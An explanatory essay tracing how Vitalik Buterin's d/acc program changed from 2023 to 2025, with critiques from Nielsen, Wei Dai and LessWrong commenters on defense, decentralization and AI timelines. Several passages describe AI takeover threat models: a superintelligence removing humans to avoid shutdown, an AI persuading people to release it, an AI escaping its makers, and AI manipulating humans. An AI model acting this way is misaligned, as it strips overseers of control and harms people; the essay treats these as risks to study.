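# How the d/acc Program Changed Between Its 2023 Statement and Its 2025 Restatement

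## What the 2023 essay proposed

d/acc is a program for choosing which technologies to speed up. Its supporters want more defensive technology, meaning technology that makes protecting people easier relative to harming them, and they want to build it in a decentralized and democratic way, without handing control to a small group. The name is short for "defensive acceleration", although the "d" can also stand for decentralization, democracy or "differential". It comes from Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay that appeared on 27 November 2023. Buterin restated the program on 5 January 2025 in "d/acc: one year later", where he had a harder question to answer: what to do if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

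Buterin created Ethereum at 19. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions and programs that many independent computers maintain so that no single owner can alter it. In late 2023 it was the second most valuable blockchain. Fortune (2023) put the essay at 10,000 words and presented it as the latest sign that Buterin's influence had spread well beyond cryptocurrency.

### What prompted the essay

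Six weeks earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that markets and technology form a "techno-capital machine" that raises living standards without end. He wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called those deaths "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as names for a campaign that he said had demoralized society for sixty years.

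Andreessen also supported effective accelerationism, or e/acc. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the movement began in May 2022 with a tweet from "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon. Its founding document, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from thermodynamics and treats life as matter that rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings. Supporters held that people learn to manage a new technology by building it. They opposed the field of AI safety, and their name mocked effective altruism, the movement that aims to do the most good. The founders said they favored work on aligning AI with human welfare but objected to using fear as a guide. On the other side, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause development of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

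On 17 November, the board of OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said it had lost confidence in his ability to lead and, as Fortune (2024) recalled, explained little else. Employees threatened to quit en masse, and Metz, in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (2023), reported his formal return on 29 November under a new initial board of three. Buterin wrote his essay during these events and connected the dispute with the worry that OpenAI was moving too fast. Later evidence weakens that connection. According to OpenAI's summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Buterin's main complaint, which the review does not refute, was about OpenAI's structure. The founders had meant the board to be a check on reckless moves, but in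 his view it turned out to be five unaccountable people who acted on secret information and would not explain themselves.

### The case for defense

Buterin began with the harm of delaying progress, a point on which he and Andreessen largely agree. He reproduced a chart of life expectancy, which rose across the world over the last century. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the overall rise is far larger than any of them. Delaying such progress by even a decade would therefore do enormous harm. He accepted the e/acc complaint that the American drug regulator is far too cautious, citing the slow approval of covid tests and malaria vaccines. He was uneasy about slowing even a single sector, because the sectors depend so heavily on one another.

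Buterin disagreed with Andreessen about the direction of technology. London's air is far cleaner than it was in the Great Smog of 1952, and the ozone layer is recovering. Buterin argued that in such cases one version of civilization's technology caused the damage and the next repaired it, but only because people set out to make that happen. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to save the ozone layer, and decades of concern about the climate drew engineers, companies and public research money into solar power. Buterin concluded that a society has to choose such directions, because the pursuit of profit alone would not have led to them.

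Buterin proposed choosing which technologies to develop by how they affect the balance between attack and defense. Some technologies make it easier to act against other people's interests, and others make it easier to resist such acts, ideally without help from a large central body. He argued that a world where defense is easy has fewer deaths, wastes less on conflict, and gives free government a better chance. Switzerland, for example, leaves great power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and it has survived among stronger neighbors partly because of its mountains. Rugged terrain also sheltered stateless societies in Zomia, the highland region of Southeast Asia that the political scientist James C. Scott described. The open steppes of Eurasia were the reverse case, with terrain that favored attackers.

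The historical argument is weak because Buterin picked examples that fit it and did not ask how many mountainous countries ended up under warlords or kings. Technology also differs from terrain in that people make and sell it, while nobody designs terrain.

Buterin's other, better reason for linking defense with freedom is that defensive technology reduces the need for punishment. Groups without a central authority are fairly good at rewarding what they like but bad at punishing what they dislike. Buterin learned this when he proposed negative contributions for a grants program in the Ethereum community and many participants hated them. Mob justice is a more familiar example. Even democratic organizations therefore tend to leave punishment to a central board. If vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to pursue people who spread disease, and if software is secure, they have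 less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers.

The essay's practical conclusion is to build defenses and to distrust any plan to save the world that depends on a few people using great power wisely. Buterin criticized e/acc on the same grounds, since its enthusiasm for military technology seemed to him to require faith that America would always be on the right side. He still held this view in 2026, when *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) attacked a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option. Under that plan, well-meaning AI companies would build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin considers this functionally the same as an openly nationalist race.

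Buterin acknowledged that d/acc drew on an older idea, *differential technology development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Buterin told effective altruists that d/acc was a rebranding of this idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values. A worldwide surveillance system that prevented every pandemic might count as protective technology under the older definition, but it would still be objectionable under d/acc because of those values.

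Both versions need a way to distinguish protective technologies from dangerous ones. Buterin admitted that the boundary is blurred, but compared "defense" to "freedom", a word that stays useful although people argue over hard cases. Nielsen was less comfortable with the distinction, and in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), posted two days after the essay, he pointed out that many nuclear states describe their arsenals as defensive. A simple test based on who can kill whom also fails, because one country could kill people in another by withholding a vaccine, and that would not make the vaccine a weapon. Nielsen thought most technologies have both defensive and offensive uses. Buterin's comparison is good enough for air filters but helps much less with AI, which is useful to both attackers and defenders.

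Buterin sorted defensive technology into four areas:

- Physical defense covers infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected in wartime.
- Biological defense covers cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that reach people around the world within a month.
- Cyber defense covers secure devices, software and cryptography, for attacks where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is.
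- Information defense covers tools against scams and falsehoods, where they often cannot agree; his favorite was Community Notes, which shows Twitter users the corrections that people across the political spectrum approve.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a tool from cyber defense, recur throughout Buterin's program. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A person with a digital passport could use one to prove to a website that they are a unique citizen of a given country without revealing which citizen they are. The site could then keep out spam and fake accounts without a company or government deciding who is trustworthy. Buterin conceded that other things he liked fit the d/acc label badly, such as pol.is, a website that finds points of agreement between hostile groups. He was content to call that democracy acceleration.

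### What Buterin feared from AI

Buterin thought all this would be worth doing even if AI turned out to be harmless, which he did not expect. He put AI in the same small class as humans surpassing the other apes, because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake ours. People who call AI "just another technology" put it in a much larger class with the printing press and the airplane, whose critics were wrong on balance. Buterin was concerned about *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

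The worst outcome is extinction, and the argument that AI could cause it relies on *instrumental convergence*. An AI with almost any goal will be better able to achieve it if it has more resources and nobody can shut it down. The Earth is full of resources, and humans are an obvious threat to the machine's safety, so a superintelligent AI could have reason to remove them without hating them. The natural remedy is to give the AI the goal of protecting people, but nobody knew how to do that in a way that would survive an unexpected situation. This general problem, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend, is called *misalignment*.

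Buterin cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5 to 10% on average. He noted that this is about the same as the chance that a given person will die of injury or some other non-biological cause. The figure reflects little more than expert opinion, since there are no past extinctions by AI to check it against. He did not rely on it heavily. He called the whole line of reasoning speculative and warned against stories with many steps, but added that these arguments had survived over a decade of scrutiny and deserved at least a little worry.

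Buterin wanted more from a future with superintelligent AI than human survival. When he asked people which depiction of such a future they would want to live in, the most common answer by far was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where humans live long and comfortable lives alongside superintelligent AIs called Minds. But the Minds run everything, and Buterin described the humans as "pets". *Star Trek* keeps humans in command of their computers, but he doubted that this could last. A human commander would be slower and worse informed than the machine, and a civilization that insisted on human command would lose to one that did not. The machine might also persuade humans to release it. Buterin asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and whether they could persuade the child to sign a release if they had enough time.

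Nielsen thought the argument was partly true but overstated. Chess programs are far better than any human and chess is fiercely competitive, yet people still hold the world championship and run the game. This is a fair objection to the bare claim that the stronger player takes over. But rival states and companies have no equivalent of the organizers who can keep machines out of a chess tournament.

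Buterin's remaining fear was that AI could let human rulers make a dictatorship permanent. As the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away" suggests, even despots have been limited by distance, by how many people they can watch, and by officials who dilute their orders. Modern transport had already made distance less of a limit, and Buterin feared that AI would let rulers watch everybody. If OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, a political elite of 500, or a board of five, might control a country with similar tools. Soldiers and officials have checked tyrants by refusing orders, but robot armies would remove that check, and opponents would have nowhere remote to regroup. Buterin therefore did not accept every arrangement that would prevent extinction.

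### Two routes he rejected and one he preferred

Many of the people most worried about AI wanted a single body in charge of it. One proposal was a multinational consortium with the sole right to build the most advanced systems. Another was a "pivotal act", a single intervention by a powerful AI that would leave humans in charge and make the world easier to defend from then on. Buterin objected that people do not trust any institution with such power. In his own online polls, majorities preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any one group monopolize it. A successful consortium would effectively be a small world government, and it might reduce the risk of extinction while making permanent dictatorship more likely.

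Opponents of a single body favored what Buterin called polytheistic AI, in which many companies build many AIs so that none grows far stronger than the rest. He liked the spirit of this idea but thought the arrangement would be unstable. Many markets tend toward monopoly, and Ethereum had kept its own network diverse only through constant deliberate effort. With AI, the shift could be sudden, because a system that improves itself may pull ahead of its rivals, after which no human force could restore the balance. Nielsen agreed that the arrangement would be unstable, since information markets so often go to one winner. The essay also argued that even a stable balance among superintelligent AIs would leave humans as pets.

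Buterin himself preferred AI that extends human thought instead of replacing it. The first steps he wanted were modest, such as image tools that let the artist and the AI take turns revising a draft. Most image generators in 2023 took one instruction from the user and did the rest. When people use their judgment at every stage, they have less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI, which then has fewer chances to do something nobody wanted.

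Buterin recognized that his argument against *Star Trek* applies here too, because a person at a keyboard is slow, and even a team with good tools would lose to an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. His answer began with brain-computer interfaces, which would cut the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological enhancement of the brain might come next, and eventually people might upload their minds to computers. He granted that the later stages are weird and that a device that reads and writes to the brain is dangerous in itself. Because of that danger, he wanted a security-minded open-source movement to take the lead over closed companies. The route also appealed to him because it gives engineers something to build, while the safety movement mostly told them to stop.

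Nielsen was more pessimistic about who would benefit. Anyone may modify an open-source web browser, but only a tiny fraction of people have the skill, and fewer have the time. Everyone else uses what the developers release. People whose minds depend on open-source implants could be in the same position.

### What the essay left undecided

Nielsen's most important criticism was about money. Buterin had written that profit will not lead to the right technologies, but had not specified what change to the market would. Safety is often a *public good*, which benefits many people whether or not they pay for it, so markets underfund it. Buterin urged developers to build profitable things that also help humanity, but Nielsen doubted that this appeal to values could overcome a shortage with economic causes.

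He gave the example of covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He suggested that the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. Andreessen, by contrast, cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value of their inventions, and took it as proof that innovation is a kind of philanthropy. But an investor who will receive such a small share of the benefit has little reason to fund the next vaccine, which is Nielsen's problem.

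Nielsen described a different way to supply safety in his February 2026 essay "Which Future?", quoted in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026). He observes that societies dealt with fire by changing the world around matches rather than by making matches safe. They used materials, surveillance and institutions, under an expensive fire code that many people dislike. Such a code settles who pays, because the law obliges builders to. Buterin had not spelled out anything so coercive in 2023, although he told libertarians that d/acc could accept government intervention if cultural change failed.

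Nielsen also asked what happens if defense is impossible. Humanity has usually met a growing threat with a growing response, as it did with the ozone hole, and he saw d/acc as a way to strengthen that response. But there may be what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could wreck civilization and would be trivial to make once somebody knew how. He thought the only workable protection against those is for nobody to find out how to make them. To him, d/acc seemed very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if they do, it is a good start that doesn't address the central danger.

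In the 2023 essay, Buterin wrote that society should discourage technologies that favor attack, but he gave no procedure for doing so. He wondered in passing whether a ban on the most advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing. He proposed no limit on *compute*, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, and no rule about who should be liable when an AI system causes harm.

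The essay also gives no date by which the defenses have to be ready, and no *AI timelines*, which are estimates of how soon a given level of AI capability will arrive. This omission is serious for the merger of humans and machines, which is possible only if brain-computer interfaces mature before independent superintelligence does. It does little harm to the case for cleaner air or better passwords, since they are useful whenever they come.

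Buterin was equally vague about money. He thought a "medium amount of funding" could bring about the world of strong biological defenses. The funder he knew best was Balvi, which pays for open-source work against airborne disease and exists because of a large accidental windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021.

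## How the 2025 essay redrew the program

In the 2023 essay, readers could choose which of several words the "d" stood for. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, joined the words into the formula "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". A technology now has to meet all the conditions at once. The 2025 essay kept the four areas of defense and the argument that free governments do best where defense is easy. Where defense is hard, Buterin expected a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest.

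Switzerland and Zomia also returned as models, but he now contrasted them with the lords and castles of medieval feudalism. A castle is an excellent defense, but it also made the lord who owned it more powerful. Freedom therefore depends on who controls the defenses as well as on how easy defense is. This corrects the impression, which the mountain examples of 2023 might give, that easy defense guarantees freedom.

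### Removing one element at a time

Buterin explained the formula by describing the philosophy that remains when someone gives up each part of it.

Without the concern for defense, d/acc becomes a decentralized version of e/acc. Buterin noted that some people who call themselves d/acc hold this view and describe their focus as "OFFENSE". He thought other, more moderate enthusiasts for decentralized AI paid too little attention to defense. Spreading a technology widely may stop one feared group from ruling the world. But if the technology favors attackers, a catastrophe could happen at any time, or somebody could pose as a protector and then stay in power permanently. Decentralization also does nothing to stop AIs collectively from taking power from humanity.

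The point about protectors is strong. The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays on AI policy, similarly argues that catastrophes have historically led to government power grabs, so people who value liberty should be the strongest supporters of technology that prevents catastrophes. But the argument only works if the technology being accelerated favors attackers. Buterin did not establish this for AI, and a supporter of e/acc can deny it. The dispute was still going in March 2026, when Buterin and Guillaume Verdon debated on a podcast. The episode description for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) sums up d/acc as accelerating "carefully". That makes it sound like a slower e/acc, although d/acc is mainly about direction.

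Without decentralization, the program would accept central control for the sake of safety. Buterin quoted an extreme scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He put much milder practices on the same spectrum, including the closed-source norms that help biotechnology avoid public scrutiny. He objected that the center is often the source of the danger, citing covid as evidence. Governments funded gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and he thought this research may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that covid is airborne. Coercive distancing and vaccine mandates led to a political backlash that he thought might last for decades.

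The World Health Organization's delay is the best of these examples, because one mistaken authority can misdirect precautions in many countries at once. The laboratory example is weaker. Nobody has proved that covid came from a laboratory, and proof would do little to support decentralization, since more independent laboratories doing such work would mean more places where a leak could start. The examples show that central bodies make serious mistakes, but Buterin did not show that decentralization is safer, because he did not compare these mistakes with those of decentralized bodies.

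The last variant keeps decentralized defense but replaces acceleration with slowing technology down or shrinking the economy. Buterin repeated his argument that delay does great harm, and added that a slowdown is unstable unless a totalitarian government enforces it, because whoever cheats the most, and can plausibly deny it, will get ahead. He granted that restraint sometimes works, as with European food and nuclear non-proliferation so far, but he did not think it could work forever.

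This is a good argument against a permanent, general slowdown, but a much weaker one against a short delay in a single field. Non-proliferation has held up fairly well for over half a century, and a delay in AI would only have to last until defenses were ready. Buterin allowed for such a delay later in the same essay, where he described a temporary cut in compute that he would accept if milder rules were not enough.

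His point about cheating also applies to d/acc, because a builder who ignores the balance between attack and defense may get ahead of one who respects it. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a related doubt about whether a culture of d/acc would be enough to keep people building only suitable technology in the year 2200. It favors leaving future generations with incentives to do so.

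Removing the parts one at a time shows that each excludes something the others would allow, but it doesn't show what to do when they conflict. Buterin also removed "decentralized" and "democratic" as a pair, although a policy can be one without the other. A majority could vote for the freedom tags, which would be democratic but not decentralized. Buterin had also described in 2023 how the Ethereum community gauged opinion on contentious changes with a tool called Carbonvote. It counted people's holdings of ether, Ethereum's currency, so a few wealthy holders dominated the result. Such a vote takes the decision away from a central committee without being very democratic.

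### Survive and thrive

By 2025 Buterin thought that the program needed a vision of what people would do with their safety, in addition to decentralized defense. He borrowed the word "empowerment" from the European Pirate Parties of the late 2000s. It covers freedom from interference by other people, governments or superintelligent machines, and the knowledge and resources to shape one's own life. The defenses on the 2023 chart, which sorted them into physical and digital kinds, mostly protected the freedom from interference, so he added an axis that runs from "survive" to "thrive".

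Buterin claimed that in every area the science that helps people survive is closely related to the science that helps them thrive. One of his examples is research on viral persistence, in which a virus remains in the body after the initial illness. Viral persistence may explain why Long Covid is such a problem. There are also signs that it may cause Alzheimer's disease, and if it does, dealing with viral persistence throughout the body may be key to solving aging. Each step is less certain than the one before, so the example shows only a possible connection.

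Another example is the cheap, small imaging equipment that the company Openwater is building. Buterin listed uses against tiny blood clots, persistent viruses and cancers, and said the same equipment could serve brain-computer interfaces. In *the d/acc conference was great*, Chen described an Openwater talk at a later d/acc event. The device images the brain with infrared light and ultrasound, and it can destroy parts of the brain from the inside. The company had treated cancer in mice and depression in 20 people. These early results show medical promise, but the device is not purely defensive because it can destroy brain tissue.

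The tools for finding agreement are a better example, because the survive and thrive versions use similar algorithms. Community Notes was made for a hostile environment, and pol.is for reasonably cooperative groups. Pol.is fit the defense label badly in 2023, but it can sit at the thrive end of the new chart.

### A place for brain-computer interfaces

The new axis also closed a larger gap between Buterin's case for defense and his answer to superintelligence. In 2023 that answer was for humans to merge gradually with AI, which had little to do with defense. In 2025 he conceded that the earlier essay had felt like an argument for a safer world followed by "some unrelated ideas for how we might do superintelligence".

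Buterin kept the route, which he said was far from original to him. He added virtual reality and myoelectrics (which reads electrical signals from muscles) to the devices that would tighten the feedback between people and AI.

Buterin now had a reason to want brain-computer interfaces long before any merger with AI, because they could let people communicate their thoughts and intentions to each other in much more detail. He therefore counted them as both information defense and a technology for cooperation. The interfaces also connect with his work on privacy. He observed that people will often share information for biotechnology only if they are confident that it will be used for one purpose, which cryptography can help guarantee. People would presumably want the same guarantee for recordings of their brains.

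The repair works better for cooperation than for defense. People who understand each other's intentions may be harder to turn against each other, but a channel that carries thoughts in more detail could also make manipulation more effective. Better communication between people is also different from keeping pace with a superintelligent AI, which was the devices' role in the 2023 argument. The chart gives no new reason to think they could fill that role. Buterin also noted that the leading brain-computer interface projects are proprietary, so they don't currently meet his condition of decentralization.

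### The d/acc day at Devcon

Buterin thought a conference had already shown that d/acc could unite such different fields. Devcon, the conference for Ethereum developers, took place in Bangkok from 12 to 15 November 2024 and hosted a "d/acc Discovery Day" on the 14th. Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day*, the organizers' announcement, lists themes including cryptocurrency as security technology, pandemic prevention, neurotechnology and longevity, physical resilience, decentralized AI, and "public epistemics", or tools that help the public work out what is true. Buterin was one of the organizers, but the announcement expanded d/acc as "decentralized accelerationism", which sounds like the version without defense that he criticized two months later.

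Buterin opened the day with a ten-minute talk. Etherscan's *Devcon SEA*, an attendee's recap, says he discussed pandemics, cybersecurity, disasters and misinformation, as well as longevity research, affordable housing and renewable energy. The thrive side of the program was therefore present before the essay named it. Devcon's schedule then listed five consecutive talks on neurotechnology, including one on whole brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain in a computer. Jay Baxter was scheduled to speak on Community Notes shortly after noon. After lunch, the schedule listed Alina Chan on the challenges of leaving laboratory outbreaks to scientists, Mary Lou Jepsen on medical devices, and David Denkenberger on resilience to global catastrophes.

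Buterin shared the 31-minute closing panel with Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado, two economists who were skeptical in different ways. Hanson, of George Mason University, doubted that the AI problem was urgent. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, since people would know more later and would see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. He had his own reason to come to Devcon. For decades he had been developing the idea of using betting markets to settle disputed questions and guide governments, and cryptocurrency projects had recently begun substantial trials of it, as he explained in *Public epistemics and futarchy* (2024).

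Dourado, chief economist at the Abundance Institute and an advocate of faster American economic growth, questioned how new d/acc was. In the abstract of *The political economy of d/acc* (2024), he points out that economic history is full of private groups that supplied public goods, and suggests that their methods could reduce the risks of AI without central control.

Buterin wrote that people at the event enjoyed learning about each other's fields, and he took this as evidence that d/acc could build a broad coalition. That evidence is an organizer's impression of one day, and part of the coalition was already in his circle. Dourado, co-organizer Vincent Weisser and Juan Benet, who spoke on neurotechnology, had all given feedback on the 2023 essay.

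The coalition has grown since then. A research center at the University of California, Berkeley, co-hosted another d/acc day in March 2025. The program reproduced in cryptoevents.global's *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley* (2025) includes a talk by Jason Crawford titled "d/acc: The first 150 years". A d/acc day in Buenos Aires in November 2025 had speakers from Bhutan and from ARIA, a British government research agency, though visitors still needed a ticket to an Ethereum event (d/acc Day, 2025). The startup investor Entrepreneur First also ran a program called "def/acc", which 80,000 Hours promoted with its interview of Buterin.

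### What the wider program still excludes

The wider chart made room for more allies but made it harder to say what falls outside d/acc. The Berkeley program included open-source humanoid robots, and Buenos Aires had talks on regenerative farming and reducing food waste. The robots are a surprising choice, given Buterin's 2023 warning about robot armies. Publishing a robot's design makes it harder for one company to control the technology, but doesn't make the robot better at defense than at attack.

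If helping people thrive were enough to qualify, d/acc would include almost every useful technology and would hardly differ from general enthusiasm for progress. Buterin's claim that the two ends of the axis share their science doesn't prevent this, because attackers can use the same science. Someone who learns how viruses persist in the body might use that knowledge to design a more harmful virus. Buterin also listed only cases that fit his pattern and did not look for exceptions.

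The axis can also be read more strictly, as applying only to technologies that already meet the conditions of the formula. This reading fits the essay better, because Buterin still wanted tools that are naturally more effective for building and protecting than for destroying. Under it, d/acc still excludes universal surveillance and technology that favors attackers, however much good either might do, and it would also exclude some of what its own events have featured.

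Even the stricter reading leaves open what to build first. The 2023 chart at least gave priority to defense, while the 2025 chart includes both a cure for aging and an air filter, with no way to rank them. People could build both if superintelligence were fifty years away, but Buterin wrote that it might also arrive in five. In that case, spending on longevity could take money from defenses that people need sooner.

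## The objection from short AI timelines

Buterin thought the strongest objection to his 2023 essay came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that developers might need only three years to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work about as well as people can, and three more to reach superintelligence. If the world had fifty years, they granted, people could concentrate on building the defenses he proposed. On the shorter schedule, speeding up good technologies would not be enough to prevent a disaster. Society would also have to slow down harmful ones through strong regulation, which might anger powerful people.

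Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI that arrives before the world is ready for it could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future.
2. Superintelligent AI will probably arrive within about six years.
3. Good defenses will take much longer than that to build and spread, even if people hurry.
4. Preventing the disaster therefore requires slowing dangerous AI as well as speeding up defenses.
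5. The companies and governments that build AI will not slow down enough by choice.
6. Governments therefore need to impose strong rules.

The conclusion follows only if defenses will be late and developers will not restrain themselves, though Buterin's summary does not spell out either claim. The claim about defenses matters more than the more widely discussed forecast about AI, because six years is short only compared with the time that defenses take. If AI helped people design vaccines and repair software quickly enough, six years might be enough. More time would not help against an attack that has no defense at all, which is what Nielsen feared.

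Buterin could not easily deny that developers will keep racing, because his own point about cheating casts doubt on whether regulation will work and even more doubt on voluntary restraint.

### Early criticism on LessWrong

Most of the argument, including its conclusion but not its dates, had already appeared on the forum LessWrong in late 2023, soon after the first essay. One reader remarked that d/acc could not unite everyone who worried about AI, because some of them thought speeding up certain technologies would not prevent doom unless people also slowed or paused others.

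Another reader doubted that Buterin's examples of technology repairing its own damage apply to AI. People lived with smog, acid rain and the thinning ozone layer for years before dealing with them, but they might get only one try with superintelligence, because the first failure could be large and fast enough to kill everyone.

Buterin himself had supplied the main premise of this criticism. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, he wrote in 2023 that even the worst climate change, pandemic or nuclear war would leave islands of civilization that could rebuild. A superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might leave no survivors, and even Mars would be unsafe. If that is right, the recovery of the ozone layer is weak evidence about AI. The same limit applies to Nielsen's more hopeful point that people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable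 ones. His examples, which include asbestos and DDT, show that restraint is possible, and this helps the argument for slowing AI. But people gave up those two only after decades of use.

One commenter on the forum doubted that the first failure would be final. If an AI escaped from its makers and was one generation ahead of the systems they still controlled, its advantage would depend on how much real-world power it gained from more computing and better algorithms. If the gains were logarithmic, each tenfold increase in resources would add only the same fixed amount of power, so the escaped AI would not be much stronger than its predecessor. People could then use the last version they trusted to fight the new one, provided they still held most of the computers and weapons. The commenter thought the algorithms of 2023 showed diminishing returns, but admitted that a different algorithm might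 not.

Buterin gave a reason to expect the opposite in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a organization that gives career advice to people who want to do good. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, he said, the ratio of power between the strongest and the rest stays constant. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes a large one. In the worst case, somebody suddenly finds a large improvement, such as a way to multiply compute by a hundred, and uses it to find all the others before anyone else can. Falling back on an older, trusted AI works only if growth is slow enough for that AI to remain useful. Nobody knows which kind of growth to expect near superintelligence, so "only one try" is a serious possibility but not an established fact.

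Different doubts came on LessWrong from Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose 1998 proposal for a digital currency, b-money, anticipated Bitcoin. He sympathized with Buterin's aims but worried that AI might undermine each of them.

Dai used manipulation as an example of where defense is at a disadvantage. He considered manipulating a human a straightforward optimization problem, while teaching an AI to protect people from manipulation seemed much harder. The attacker's AI can learn from a clear result, such as whether the target sent the money, but the defender's AI has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, and people often disagree about where the line is.

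Dai argued against decentralization on the grounds that AGI could make coordination easier. A large company puts a lot of effort into coordinating employees who have different interests, which helps keep companies from growing without limit. Copies of a single AGI could share the same goals, so they could profitably take over much larger parts of the economy. Dai also feared that AI would speed up science and technology more than philosophy, because researchers can train an AI on questions whose answers they can check. Humanity would then acquire new powers faster than it learned to use them well.

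Dai's doubts apply even if superintelligence is a long way off. If AI naturally favors attackers and large organizations, an extra forty years will help only if people use them to counter this, and Dai was unsure that would be enough. However, he claimed that defense is at a disadvantage in "at least one area", and manipulation may be an unusually bad one for defenders. In cybersecurity, a defender can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but no similar proof exists for a conversation.

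Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for over two decades that AI could cause human extinction, later argued that societies don't build defenses in time even against smaller dangers. In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, he addressed people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI, though he had not yet read Buterin's specific argument. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of psychosis induced by other AIs, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that governments had not even shut down gain-of-function research after covid.

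The covid example depends on the unproven laboratory origin of the virus. The chatbot example is better, because the harm came from AI and the missing defense would have been AI too. But the harm affected a limited number of people, so Yudkowsky's example does not refute Nielsen's more optimistic account, in which the response grows with the threat. It does suggest that the response may start late, which is a problem if the first large failure leaves no chance to recover.

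### Buterin's view between the two essays

In the 2024 interview, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9%, down from about 10% the year before. He had lowered it mainly because progress seemed slower than many people had expected. He felt that AI had improved more between March 2022 and March 2023 than over the following year. He suspected that much of the earlier improvement came from a one-time discovery that spending enormous sums on training pays off. He therefore thought it less likely than he had in 2023 that everything would go wrong within five years.

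His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was surprised by Buterin's suggestion that spending had become a bottleneck, since people thought GPT-4 had cost about $100 million, far less than a large technology company could afford. Later progress has supported Wiblin's doubt more than Buterin's theory. In November 2026, Buterin himself illustrated how far AI had come by comparing the chatbots of 2024 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

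Wiblin's own estimate of the risk was similar, and he called it almost the most inconvenient number possible, because the benefits of fast progress would clearly outweigh a risk of one in a thousand, while carrying on at one in two would be crazy. Buterin compared the problem to covid, which was bad enough to need a response but mild enough for people to fight over what the response should be. Had it been no worse than flu, nobody would have cared, and had it killed 45% of those infected, everyone would have agreed to close everything in the first two months. The timelines objection faces the same difficulty, since even someone who accepts that superintelligence is six years away has to decide how much delay a 9% risk justifies, when delay also postpones cures and other benefits.

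Buterin told 80,000 Hours that there was a "fair critique" of his long list of defensive technologies. The critique was that the list would be the most important thing in the world if AI timelines were fifty years, but that nothing on it would be finished in time if they were five. He gave some probability to timelines of five, fifty and five hundred years, and thought it valuable to do some work for each case.

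His second answer was directed at people who only want a delay. He said they have to explain what the extra time is for. Building a world with strong defenses, where humans can keep their place, would be one reason to want it. This is a good reply to a campaign for a pause that has no further plan, but it doesn't meet the objection because it doesn't explain how anyone would get the extra years.

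Wiblin pressed the point with a cynical explanation of why the essay had pleased both camps, from Andreessen to an account called "AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes". Perhaps, he suggested, it had avoided the question of whether to slow AI down. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension. He thought he could achieve more by influencing what people build and which incentives governments create than by pushing on "the big one-dimensional lever".

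Buterin's distrust of central power helps explain why he avoided that approach. Wiblin suggested that the public quarrel about rogue AI might really be about whether to trust authority, and Buterin agreed. He said many people could accept their own government as a world dictator but would feel differently about a major government chosen at random. Buterin comes from Russia, where the police may let a protest happen, identify the participants from camera footage with facial recognition, and knock on their doors weeks later. Someone with these examples in mind can accept every premise about dangerous AI and still hesitate to give governments strong new powers.

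### What Buterin conceded in 2025

In January 2025 Buterin conceded that his first essay had not said how to slow dangerous technology, beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He then considered which regulations he would support in the worst case, where the risk from AI is very high and superintelligence may be as little as five years away. He would start with legal liability for harm. If he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would add a reserve power to cut the world's AI compute temporarily.

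Buterin admitted that his program lacked a policy for the worst case, but he did not predict that it would happen. In the same essay he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in five years or in fifty. The emergency measures are for a world that is both dangerous and short of time, so they are not evidence that he expected superintelligence by 2030.

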